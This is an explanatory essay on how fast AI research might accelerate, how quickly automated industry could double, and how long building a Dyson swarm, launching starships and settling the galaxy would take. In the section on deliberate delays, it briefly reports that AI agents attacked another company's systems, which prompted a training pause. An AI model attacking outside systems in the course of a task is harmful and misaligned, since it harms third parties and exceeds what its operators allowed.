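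This reply is plausible but largely untested. The ideal experiment, according to Cunningham and colleagues, would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments, but it would be expensive. Companies have usually added researchers and chips together, so past research offers little evidence of how much thousands of extra researchers could do without extra chips.

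#### Diminishing returns and growth spurts

One small test measured how well AI agents do when the easy improvements are gone. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. When METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, the models made only small contributions.

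*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest. The robots can quickly clear the low branches, which looks like a large gain in productivity. But if they can't reach higher, the harvest soon depends on people again.

Self-improvement can also slow down when AI improves only part of the research process. Suppose that training a model involves two kinds of computation that cost the same, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that one becomes free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for a feedback loop that is strong enough to sustain itself for a while before the unimproved part holds it back.

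Growth spurts in AI research are the closest parallel to the plateaus and jumps in the history of life, but the plateaus would probably be less flat. When a spurt ends, people can still improve the part that limits progress at their usual pace, and a new AI system may later be able to take over that work too. A plateau would last a century only if both people and AI systems made almost no progress on that part.

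The spurt might also be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising training code, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI systems improve most readily where they can easily check their own results, so they might become extremely good at code and mathematics while lacking judgement in areas where feedback is slow or data are scarce. Because superintelligence has to exceed people in virtually all domains, an explosion in AI research alone would not produce it.

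### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to measure the loop as it is now, when AI does only part of the research. In the model with full automation, a 1% gain in software efficiency adds 1% to research effort. The gain is smaller now, so they calculate the strength of the loop as

r × (research effort gained per index point) × (index points gained from better software)

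The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. They take r as 1 and estimate, from the past effect of computing power, that multiplying software efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to Epoch's index. Each point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15% (1/6.5) for the loop to reach that threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues based the gain in effort on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained about 16 index points since early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on productivity. A fourfold rise in productivity over 16 points is 9% per point, which gives the feedback loop a strength of 0.56. They concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although it appeared to be strengthening.

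They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In another survey they cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put the loop's strength at only 0.14 to 0.28. The futurist Ramez Naam similarly concluded in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

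These numbers are averages over about two years, and the gain from the newest models may be larger. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Researchers are also using the systems much more. Simon Willison (2026) cited an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

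#### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, with people supervising only the general direction of that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

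At the same time, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because if 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would run only 1.35 times faster. The index also measures who leads the work, and a system can lead a project without finishing it sooner than a person would.

Later evidence suggests a larger effect on pace. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR, which examined the company's internal data, as concluding that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration of late 2025, and guessing that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR's report relies on Anthropic's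 own measure of ability and on data that outsiders cannot check.

If both figures are right, AI help now adds about 80% to Anthropic's earlier pace. That would be strong evidence that the loop exists and matters, but it would not show that the loop can sustain itself, because the company's computing power was growing throughout. Even a loop with a strength of 0.5 would speed up research as long as its other inputs kept growing. Testing whether the loop can sustain itself would require seeing whether progress kept accelerating after those inputs levelled off, or estimating their contribution much more precisely.

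The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas see the same period less favourably. According to Noahpinion, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI systems went from unreliable arithmetic to major results in about three years. The comparison fits some parts of AI research better than others. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, and it can time a faster piece of code, but checking a new design for a large model may require training the model.

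### Deliberate delay

People can also slow research down on purpose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training that August, after its agents had attacked another company's systems. The company also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its latest models, and the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (September 2026) that it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

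A few pauses of this length hardly affect a forecast measured in decades. Longer pauses might delay progress by much less than their own length. Suppose r is 0.5 and the stock of chips doubles every year, as in the last row of the first table. If all research stopped for five years while chip factories carried on, researchers would return to 32 times as many chips. They would reach the tenth doubling only about six weeks later, because most of the work would have happened on the later chips anyway. With r at 1.2, the same pause would delay the tenth doubling by about 3.4 years. If the stock of chips also stopped growing, the delay would be the full five years at any value of r.

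To add decades to the timeline, a pause would have to cover chip production as well as training, include every country that could build advanced AI, and last through many changes of government and company ownership. Each side would need a way to check that the others were complying. Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause development, but none exists. If Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system once someone finds the right method, the restrictions would also have to reach small groups with ordinary computers.

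There is some political pressure in this direction. TheZvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano has called for a pause until safety and security are much better. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition could slow the growth of computing power even without an international agreement, although companies might build elsewhere.

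### What a delay of centuries would require

Suppose AI systems can already do all AI research, and superintelligence needs another thousandfold gain in software efficiency. In the model, superintelligence takes five centuries to arrive only if r is about 0.5 and the stock of chips stays fixed. If the stock doubled every 40 years, about as slowly as the world's energy supply grows now, it would take 132 years. These times would be longer if superintelligence needed a larger gain in efficiency, and would shrink to years or decades if the stock of chips grew at anything like its present rate.

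Work that AI cannot speed up leads to a similar conclusion. If such work limits research to ten times the present pace, superintelligence would take two centuries only if it required 2,000 years of research at the present pace. Even if AI gave no help, a two-century delay would require 200 years of research at that pace. A low elasticity of substitution could cause a delay that long only if chips also stayed scarce, because more chips allow more experiments.

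Economists have found values of r that low outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives estimates that imply an r of about one third for the American economy as a whole, but about 5 for computer chips. With r at one third, ten doublings would take about 175,000 years if the stock of chips were fixed, but 17 years if it doubled every year. The estimate for the whole economy therefore implies a long delay only if chip production nearly halts, and there is little reason to prefer it to estimates for software.

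None of the sceptics discussed here argues at once that r is low, that the stock of chips is nearly fixed and that there is a long way still to go. Naam, for example, expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and doubts only that it will suddenly explode.

A ceiling on current methods could cause a long delay, a possibility the model omits. Researchers estimate r while a method still has room to improve. Near a ceiling, r would fall towards zero, and more chips would help very little. If that ceiling lay below superintelligence, further progress would require a new idea. Finding it could in principle take centuries, but only if a growing number of human and AI researchers kept failing, even with working brains to study.

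## Bottlenecks in industry: from capable AI to the first starship

Even if AI research does not stall and produces superintelligent machines, they will still have to build things. Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computation behind evolution, argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent technologies radically faster than people could. She thinks they would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machines that build objects atom by atom) "a year or two into this process".

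Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes this claim and divides it in two. The first part is that AI systems would improve very quickly once they did all AI research, which Epoch finds quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AI workers could develop almost any technology in a couple of years. That depends on how hard each technology is to develop, which Epoch found almost nobody has tried to estimate. Forecasts of economic growth don't provide these estimates, because a hundredfold rise in world output would not show whether anyone could reach another star. Epoch wants researchers to pick one technology, state what the AI workers can do, and estimate how long they would need. It knows of only one public example, a study of energy production by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving.

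### Forty-four doublings

The Sun puts out about 20 trillion times as much power as people use, so industry would have to double its energy use about 44 times to use all of the Sun's output. The table shows how long that would take at different growth rates.

| Doubling time | Time for 44 doublings |
|---|---|
| One month | 3.7 years |
| Six months | 22 years |
| One year | 44 years |
| Two years | 88 years |
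| 23 years (growth of 3% a year) | About 1,040 years |

To finish a Dyson swarm in two years, industry would have to double every 16 days from the start. After 34 of the 44 doublings, it would still use only a thousandth of the Sun's output, so if industry doubled yearly, the swarm would look negligible until the last decade of construction.

The doubling time is likely to change along the way, because the first doublings would happen in an economy full of human workers and the last in orbit around the Sun. After only about 13 doublings, energy use would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the other 31 have to happen in space.

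### From human workers to self-building factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) divides the growth of automated industry into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and advising them. Forethought guesses that this direction could double the average manual worker's output, that better-run firms would triple output, and that office workers moving to manual jobs would double it. Together these gains would be roughly tenfold, or a little over three doublings, and they happen only once. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines take over, because small things are generally faster to build.

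Forethought expects all this to start later and run more slowly than the explosion in software. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can immediately run millions of copies, but it would need years to manufacture millions of robots.

Forethought made two estimates of how long the number of robots would take to double for the first time. The first is based on American manufacturers, which add about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of physical capital they hold, so their equipment could in principle reproduce itself in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to one. The second assumes that a robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it repays its cost in five months. But that price assumes that factories already exist. Having to build new ones quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineers bring it back to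 about one. Forethought calls its note rough, and in one place it gives the first doubling time as "a few years".

Binder's more detailed estimate, in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others. He assumed that robots and computers replaced every worker but production methods stayed the same. Binder calculated that this economy would double in about a year if it reinvested everything it made. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a doubling time of 20 months if people consumed half the output.

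Growth is much slower today because extra factories are of little use without extra workers. Once an economy can manufacture its workers, it can reinvest far more of what it produces. The doubling time doesn't depend much on the price of robots, and would be just over two years even if robots and computing cost ten times Binder's central estimate. Mining is only about 1% of output, so poorer ores would slow growth only slightly. Oil is a more serious limit, because building enough capital for an economy four times larger would use up most of the oil reserves. An economy that ran on electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants would have a doubling time closer to two years.

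#### Construction delays

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction. Binder uses a simple model to show why this matters more as growth speeds up. Let a be the capital that each unit of existing capital can make in a year, L the delay before new capital starts to work, and g the growth rate. Then

g = a × e^(−gL)

The table gives the doubling times that follow.

| New capital per year, as a share of existing capital | No delay | Six-month delay | Two-year delay |
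|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 800% | 1 month | 3.5 months | 8 months |

If machines become ten times as productive, industry grows ten times as fast when there is no delay between using materials and starting production, but less than three times as fast when the delay is two years. Better machines therefore can't double industry every month unless construction also becomes much faster. Most factories now take one or two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. The average delay is only about half the construction time, because builders use the materials gradually.

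#### The slow first doubling

Today's economy also produces many houses and haircuts but few machine tools, and it has to make more machine tools before it can build many more factories. Binder found that even if full automation arrived tomorrow, electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. After that, growth would settle near one doubling a year. A slow start like this adds about four years to the 44 years.

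All these figures assume that AI can already do every job in the industrial economy. A commenter on Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, agrees that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but objects that it gives very little indication of how likely one is. The economists Trammell and Korinek support the view that such AI would raise growth dramatically. They found that fully automating production would be enough by itself, while automating research alone might not be.

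### Institutions, weak links and shortages

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt it are separate processes, and adoption can go only as fast as organisations and laws change. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and work to suit the motors, which took decades.

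Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion without stopping it. An AI system that can do a skilled person's job would fit into a firm much as a new employee does, so the firm would have less to rearrange. Regulation would also slow it down. But a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and better armed than one that didn't, and he expects some country to allow them.

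This is a good answer to a one-time delay, but it is weaker if the delay recurs, because a permit needed for every new mine, power line and factory adds to L in the formula above. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delay entirely. If each round of investment instead had to wait two years, the 80% economy in the table would need 81 years for 44 doublings, compared with 38 with no delay. The doublings would take more than two centuries only if every investment had to wait nearly 13 years before it produced anything. Some nuclear power stations have taken that long, but investments across a whole economy do not.

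#### Weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give a different reason to expect slow growth. In their model, production consists of many essential tasks, and plentiful output from one can't make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". In the terms of the previous section, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, where the part that can't speed up is the tasks that people still do.

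Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used the model to estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity since 1950 would have disappeared if firms had automated no further tasks after that year. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated, a method they call "heroic". In their projections, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060, at which point the model breaks down.

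These projections are sensitive to their assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, took much slower figures from the paper earlier the same month, with output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13% annual growth by 2040 and predicts at least 30%, based on an expectation that automation will come sooner. Even if energy use grew at 13% a year from now on, 44 doublings would take 250 years, or 117 years at 30%.

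Binder answers that workers can change jobs. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone whose job had disappeared could switch to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He expects that by then machines will probably be able to do the remaining tasks too. That is a reasonable guess about the near future, but 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings. If people had to do one task in a thousand, growth would stop after ten doublings. A fixed human workforce could support all 44 doublings only if it did less than one part in 20 trillion of the work, so an economy on the scale of a star has to run without human labour.

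Jones and Binder therefore disagree less than you would expect from their numbers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, while Binder calculates what happens after they have taken over all of them. They disagree about how long the last few tasks will take to automate. Past automation is an uncertain guide here, because no earlier machine could learn a new job the way a person does.

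Also, the only weak links that matter here are those in the process of machines building more machines. People may always prefer human babysitters and singers, but industry can grow without automating those jobs.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine objections to the idea that AI could make the economy grow ten times faster than it does today, including regulation and production bottlenecks. A commenter on Binder's first article raised another objection, that people can want only so much, and asked who would buy a car every other day if the economy doubled every month. Other commenters replied that an arms race or a grand ideological project has no natural limit. Limited demand matters more for a Dyson swarm than for a starship, because consumers have no obvious use for a star's energy output, while one determined government could pay for a launch.

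#### Electricity and chips

The AI industry already faces shortages. Companies compete for electricity to run new data centres, and in Binder's calculation electricity is the slowest of the important sectors to expand. One commenter on his work cited computer memory as an example of what happens when demand grows faster than factories can meet it. Others thought advanced chips might hold back the whole industrial explosion, because chip-making has a long and complex supply chain.

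Binder doubts this because chips make up a small part of the capital a self-building economy needs, so it could spend far more on chip factories and start them earlier. One commenter replied that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling instead of the first, and another suggested that robots could use older kinds of chip, which are easier to mass-produce. Binder admits he has not studied the question in detail.

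A lot depends on how much computing a robot's mind requires. On Binder's central estimate, a server would do the work of more than a hundred people and pay for itself in about a week. But the estimate he relies on for the computing required has a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000. Near the top of that range, the same server would take about two years to pay for itself, and chips would be one of the economy's largest expenses.

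A shortage of inputs such as electricity or chips slows growth for as long as it takes to build the missing factories. Growth could plateau for centuries only if some input could not expand at all, and that doesn't seem true of electricity or chips.

### How short could a doubling become?

Binder's one-year figure assumes production methods designed around human workers. In part 3 of his series he let the methods change, but used only techniques that exist or have existed. Robots don't need offices or payroll departments, and they make it worthwhile to return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better choice than a modern one with five if the older mill uses less equipment. Durable machines also lose much of their value, because an economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine.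 These changes shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months.

New technology might shorten it further. In many industries, costs halve after a certain number of doublings in production. Forethought assumes that robots will follow a similar curve, with their growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in their number. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every third. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the total never exceeds six years, however many doublings follow. If each doubling took at least two weeks, 44 doublings would take about seven years.

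The curve can't continue indefinitely. Forethought extended it from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. By the end of its most aggressive version, the robot population doubles in less than a second, which is physically absurd.

#### Fruit flies

Forethought uses animals to set a more sensible limit, and suggests that the fastest possible doubling time for robots is days or weeks. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Both have brains and can respond to their surroundings, so at least some fairly complex physical systems can copy themselves that fast.

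Epoch AI accepts the flies as proof that such rapid doubling is possible, but calls them weak evidence about machines. The answer depends on which animal is chosen. Elephants also have brains, and their numbers take well over a decade to double. Fruit flies also live on sugar and protein that other organisms have made, and they produce only more flies. A self-building industry has to start from rock and sunlight and make thousands of different products, including smelters, chips and power lines.

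#### Energy payback

Energy gives a firmer limit. A solar panel can't pay for its own replacement until it has produced as much energy as its construction used, and the time this takes is called the energy payback time. If all of a panel's output went into making more panels, the doubling time would be

payback time × ln 2

or about 69% of the payback time. Today's silicon panels take about a year to repay their energy, which limits an economy that runs on them to a doubling every eight months or so.

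To find out how quickly a solar power system could generate the energy used to build it, Binder designed one to last only a year, with thin plastic-film panels rolled out on the ground, iron-air batteries and 1,000 km power lines. It would generate that much energy in about ten days. After allowing for the factories that make the parts and for supply delays, he found that the energy system could double roughly every 16 days. Other versions doubled in between ten days and a month.

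This limit applies to one sector and can't serve as a forecast for the whole economy, because robots and chips have much longer supply chains than plastic film. Some parts are also unproven. Manufacturers don't yet make the solar cells at scale, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, though it would have to last a year.

The design would also run out of land. Sunlight on land averages about 200 watts per square metre, and the panels would capture a fifth of it. Covering every continent with them would supply about 6×10¹⁵ watts, about eight doublings above present energy use. So Binder's doubling time of a few weeks applies to at most eight of the 44 doublings. The rest would depend on what machines can do in space.

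### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known calculation for that stage is in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted to show that a civilisation like ours could send probes to every galaxy it could ever reach. Their first step is to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm.

They chose Mercury because it is close to the Sun and rich in metal. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.2×10²² square metres. Half the planet's mass, spread over that area, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, which is more than enough for mirrors that focus sunlight onto engines or solar cells. The work begins slowly and feeds on itself, because each batch of collectors supplies the energy to mine the next. Armstrong and Sandberg made five assumptions:

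1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight that falls on them as usable energy at Mercury.
2. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface.
3. A tenth of the energy lifts material into space, and the rest goes on breaking rock, processing it and unavoidable losses.
4. It takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in orbit.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable.

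Sunlight near Mercury carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, and lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about nine million joules. If about 3% of the sunlight's energy goes into lifting, the first square kilometre of solar collectors can lift 33 kg a second. In five years it lifts enough material to build about 670 square kilometres of collectors, which can then power the lifting of more material. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that Mercury would be completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

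The next table shows how the time changes if some of the assumptions are too generous. It uses a simplified version of this loop, in which collector area grows once per cycle.

| Assumptions | Time to build the swarm |
|---|---|
| As in the original | 29 years |
| A tenth as much material lifted for the same sunlight | 45 years |
| A hundredth as much | 94 years |
| Processing takes 20 years instead of five | 97 years |
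| A tenth as much material, and 20 years to process it | 137 years |
| No feedback, only the first square kilometre of panels | About 300 trillion years |

Armstrong and Sandberg point out that the exact efficiency hardly matters, but the timeline depends on the feedback. Their assumptions include the energy for each cycle but not the mines, launchers and factories, which have to multiply as fast as the collectors do. Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes 55 doublings, so to finish in 31 years the machinery would have to double about every seven months. That is within Binder's range for existing techniques, but his range is for an economy on Earth with every industry already in place. If the machinery on Mercury doubled once a year, the swarm would take 55 years, and if it doubled every two years, 110.

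Heat would also limit how fast Mercury could be dismantled. To remove most of the planet in four years, the launchers would need about 1.4×10²² watts. If even 1% of that ended up as heat in the ground, the surface would have to reach about 2,400 kelvin to radiate it away, well above iron's melting point of 1,811 kelvin. Keeping the surface below 1,000 kelvin would stretch this last stage from four years to at least 130. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the planet's core, but their 31-year estimate doesn't include a limit on heat.

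Lighter collectors would help with both problems. Armstrong and Sandberg expect real collectors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. If these weighed a hundredth as much as the half-millimetre layer, about 1% of Mercury would be enough, and the simplified loop would take 17 years. A Dyson swarm could therefore take from a few decades to a century or two after the first self-copying factory starts work on Mercury.

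Nobody knows when that factory will start. Armstrong and Sandberg use exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that known physics allows. They assume that people can automate any task and will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature. They suppose that self-copying machines and AI will become available "over the next few millennia", and the 31 years begin only after that. In a similar case described by Epoch AI, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, but the first rocket to do so flew 41 years later.

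### The first launch

A starship needs far less energy than a Dyson swarm provides. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can copy itself from material at its destination. The weight is a guess based on nature, since an acorn weighs about a gram and can build an oak tree out of soil, air and sunlight. They also consider a 500-tonne replicator from a cautious 1980 design by Robert Freitas.

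Fixed launchers would accelerate the probes, so each probe would carry a rocket and fuel only for slowing down. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest using electromagnetic guns, lasers or particle beams as launchers, and assume that half the energy reaches the probe. This table gives their results for launching probes to every reachable galaxy using the swarm's entire output.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
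|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title refer to the fusion rocket. A fission rocket travelling at half the speed of light needs about a million times the mass of its cargo to stop, so the replicator's weight matters a great deal.

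Launching just one of the 35-tonne probes from near Earth would take much less energy, about 10²¹ joules, or 1.6 years of the world's present supply. If the same design carried a 500-tonne replicator, it would weigh almost 600 million tonnes and need 27 million years of that supply. At 5% of light speed, a ship carrying the same replicator would weigh only about 1,800 tonnes and need eight months of present supply. Once the energy supply had doubled eight times, which on Binder's schedule would happen about 12 years after full automation, the slower launch would need less than a day's supply.

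The launcher may be harder to build than the power supply. Electronics in artillery shells can survive about 10,000 times the Earth's gravity. At that acceleration, a gun that fired probes at half the speed of light would have to be about 140 million km long, nearly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. For 5% of light speed, it would have to be over a million km long. Lasers and particle beams don't need a barrel, but they have to stay focused on the probe over similar distances. The antimatter version needs more than a kilogram of antimatter, and physicists have made only billionths of a gram.

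Cotra forecasts when AI would develop such a craft, and a convincing design might take only a year or two. Showing that it works would take longer, because the builders of a self-copying factory would want to see it make at least one complete copy, and that copy make another. If each copy took a year, as in Binder's economy, this would add a few years. Freitas's probe would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel so slowly. A full test of that design would take longer than all 44 doublings at one a year.

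## How long a galaxy takes to settle

Once a probe can copy itself, distance becomes the main limit. The far edge of the Milky Way's disc is about 77,000 light-years from the Sun. A craft that never stopped would take about 85,000 years to get there at 90% of light speed, 770,000 years at 10% and 7.7 million years at 1%. At 90%, only about 37,000 years would pass on board, but about 85,000 would still pass on Earth.

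These are minimum times for settling a galaxy. Published estimates for the whole process range from a few hundred thousand years to longer than the galaxy's age. They vary mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens at each star before the next ship leaves.

### Why exponential growth ends outside the solar system

Inside the solar system, industry can keep doubling at a steady rate until it uses all of the Sun's output. After that it needs other stars, and ships can reach only so many by a given date. Ships that leave in every direction at speed v have reached a volume of (4/3)π(vt)³ after t years. That volume grows each year by the fraction

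3/t

which is 30% a year after ten years, 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. Faster ships reach a larger volume at every date, but its growth rate falls in the same way. The disc is only about a thousand light-years thick, so once the settled region is wider than that, new stars lie only around its rim and the rate drops to about 2/t. Ten thousand years into the expansion, the next doubling would take another 4,100 years.

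Suppose an economy uses the Sun's whole output and keeps doubling every year. After ten years it needs the output of about 1,000 suns, but even at light speed its ships could have reached only about a dozen stars. (The average density that Spahn and Teufl use would give 17.) They would have to travel about 40 light-years to reach a thousand. After 37 years the economy needs the output of the whole galaxy, but fewer than a thousand stars are within reach.

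Slower growth reaches the same limit later. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) describes a calculation by Colin McInnes in which a population starts in a sphere the size of the Earth, grows by 1% a year and spreads out to keep its density constant. After 8,000 years the sphere's radius is 300 light-years, and its edge would have to move faster than light to keep the density constant. In general, the limit comes at a radius of 3v/g, where v is the edge's maximum speed and g is the growth rate. If the population doubles every year, the limit comes at just over four light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star.

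McInnes expected a population that kept growing inside this limit to exhaust its resources and collapse. Growth could slow down instead, but the geometry still rules out an industrial explosion on the scale of the galaxy, however intelligent the machines are.

### Stops between stars

Because each self-replicating probe pauses at a star to build the next ones, the settlement wave, the moving boundary between settled and unsettled stars, travels more slowly than the ships. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, give its speed for evenly spaced stars as

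wave speed = d / (d/v + T)

where d is the length of each hop, v the ship's speed and T the time between arrival and the next launch. With hops of 10 light-years at 0.1 of light speed, each flight takes 100 years. If the stop lasts 10 years, the wave advances 10 light-years every 110 years, or about 0.09 of light speed. If it lasts 1,000 years, the wave moves at about 0.009 of light speed. The far edge is 7,700 hops away, which gives these settling times:

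| Ship speed, as a share of light speed | 10-year stops | 500-year stops | 1,000-year stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 163,000 years | 3.9 million years | 7.8 million years |
| 0.1 | 847,000 years | 4.6 million years | 8.5 million years |
| 0.01 | 7.8 million years | 11.6 million years | 15.4 million years |

The middle column uses the 500 years that Freitas's 1980 probe would need to copy itself. With 1,000-year stops, raising the ships' speed from 0.1 to 0.9 of light speed shortens the total time by only 8%. Longer hops help much more. At 0.1 of light speed with the same stops, hops of 100 light-years would cut the total from 8.5 million years to 1.5 million.

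How long a stop lasts depends on how fast industry can grow from a small seed. A 30-gram replicator needs about 27 doublings to build a square kilometre of iron collectors half a millimetre thick. At Mercury's distance from a Sun-like star, the collectors need about 13 more doublings to gather the energy to launch one 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light. These 40 or so doublings take about 40 years if each takes a year, and about 1,000 years if each takes 25. A slow industrial explosion would therefore delay the settlement of the galaxy far more than it delays the first launch, because the delay recurs at every star.

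Settlers travelling from star to star would go only slightly farther than in a straight line. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) describes a program that plans which colony should settle which star, always choosing the shortest total path from the starting point. In tests on a simulated galaxy, the route to the last star was less than 1% longer than a straight line. Vallstrom estimates that settling the whole galaxy from near the centre would take 500,000 years at 0.1 of light speed if the stops are short.

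Probes could also avoid the stops. At the rate Armstrong and Sandberg calculated in *Eternity in six hours*, a Dyson swarm could launch half-light-speed probes directly at a hundred billion stars in about 18 days. The last probe would arrive after about 154,000 years. The launches would be that fast only if the replicators were tiny. With 500-tonne replicators, they would take about 800,000 years, so letting the colonies build the ships would be quicker.

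### Settlement as population growth

Much longer estimates come from models that treat settlers like a spreading species. In 1937 the statistician Ronald Fisher described how a useful gene spreads through a population that lives along a line, such as a coast:

∂n/∂t = D ∂²n/∂x² + rn(1 − n)

Here n is the share of the local population that carries the gene, r is the rate at which carriers multiply while they are rare, and D measures how far they wander. The gene advances as a wave with a steady speed of

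2√(rD)

For the galaxy, n is how full a region is and r is the population's growth rate. Suppose that people move ten light-years in a random direction about once every 17,000 years, which makes D about 0.001 square light-years per year. If the population grows by 0.1% a year, the wave moves at 0.002 of light speed and reaches the far edge after 38 million years. If it grows ten thousand times more slowly, the wave takes 3.8 billion years. The ships' speed isn't in the formula and hardly matters, because settlers in this model spend nearly all their time at home.

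The astronomer Eric Jones simulated a similar process in 1978. He assumed that population growth drives settlement and that only worlds with large populations send out ships. According to Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, the settlement wave in his simulation moved at 6% of the ships' speed. With ships travelling at 0.1 of light speed, the wave would reach the far edge of the galaxy in about 13 million years. William Newman and Carl Sagan reproduced this result in 1981 with a diffusion equation, but they argued that the growth rate should be much lower. They reasoned that a civilisation has to keep its population growth low to survive for long, and that it would then have little need for new worlds. On those assumptions, settling the Milky Way could take about as long as the galaxy has existed, or longer.

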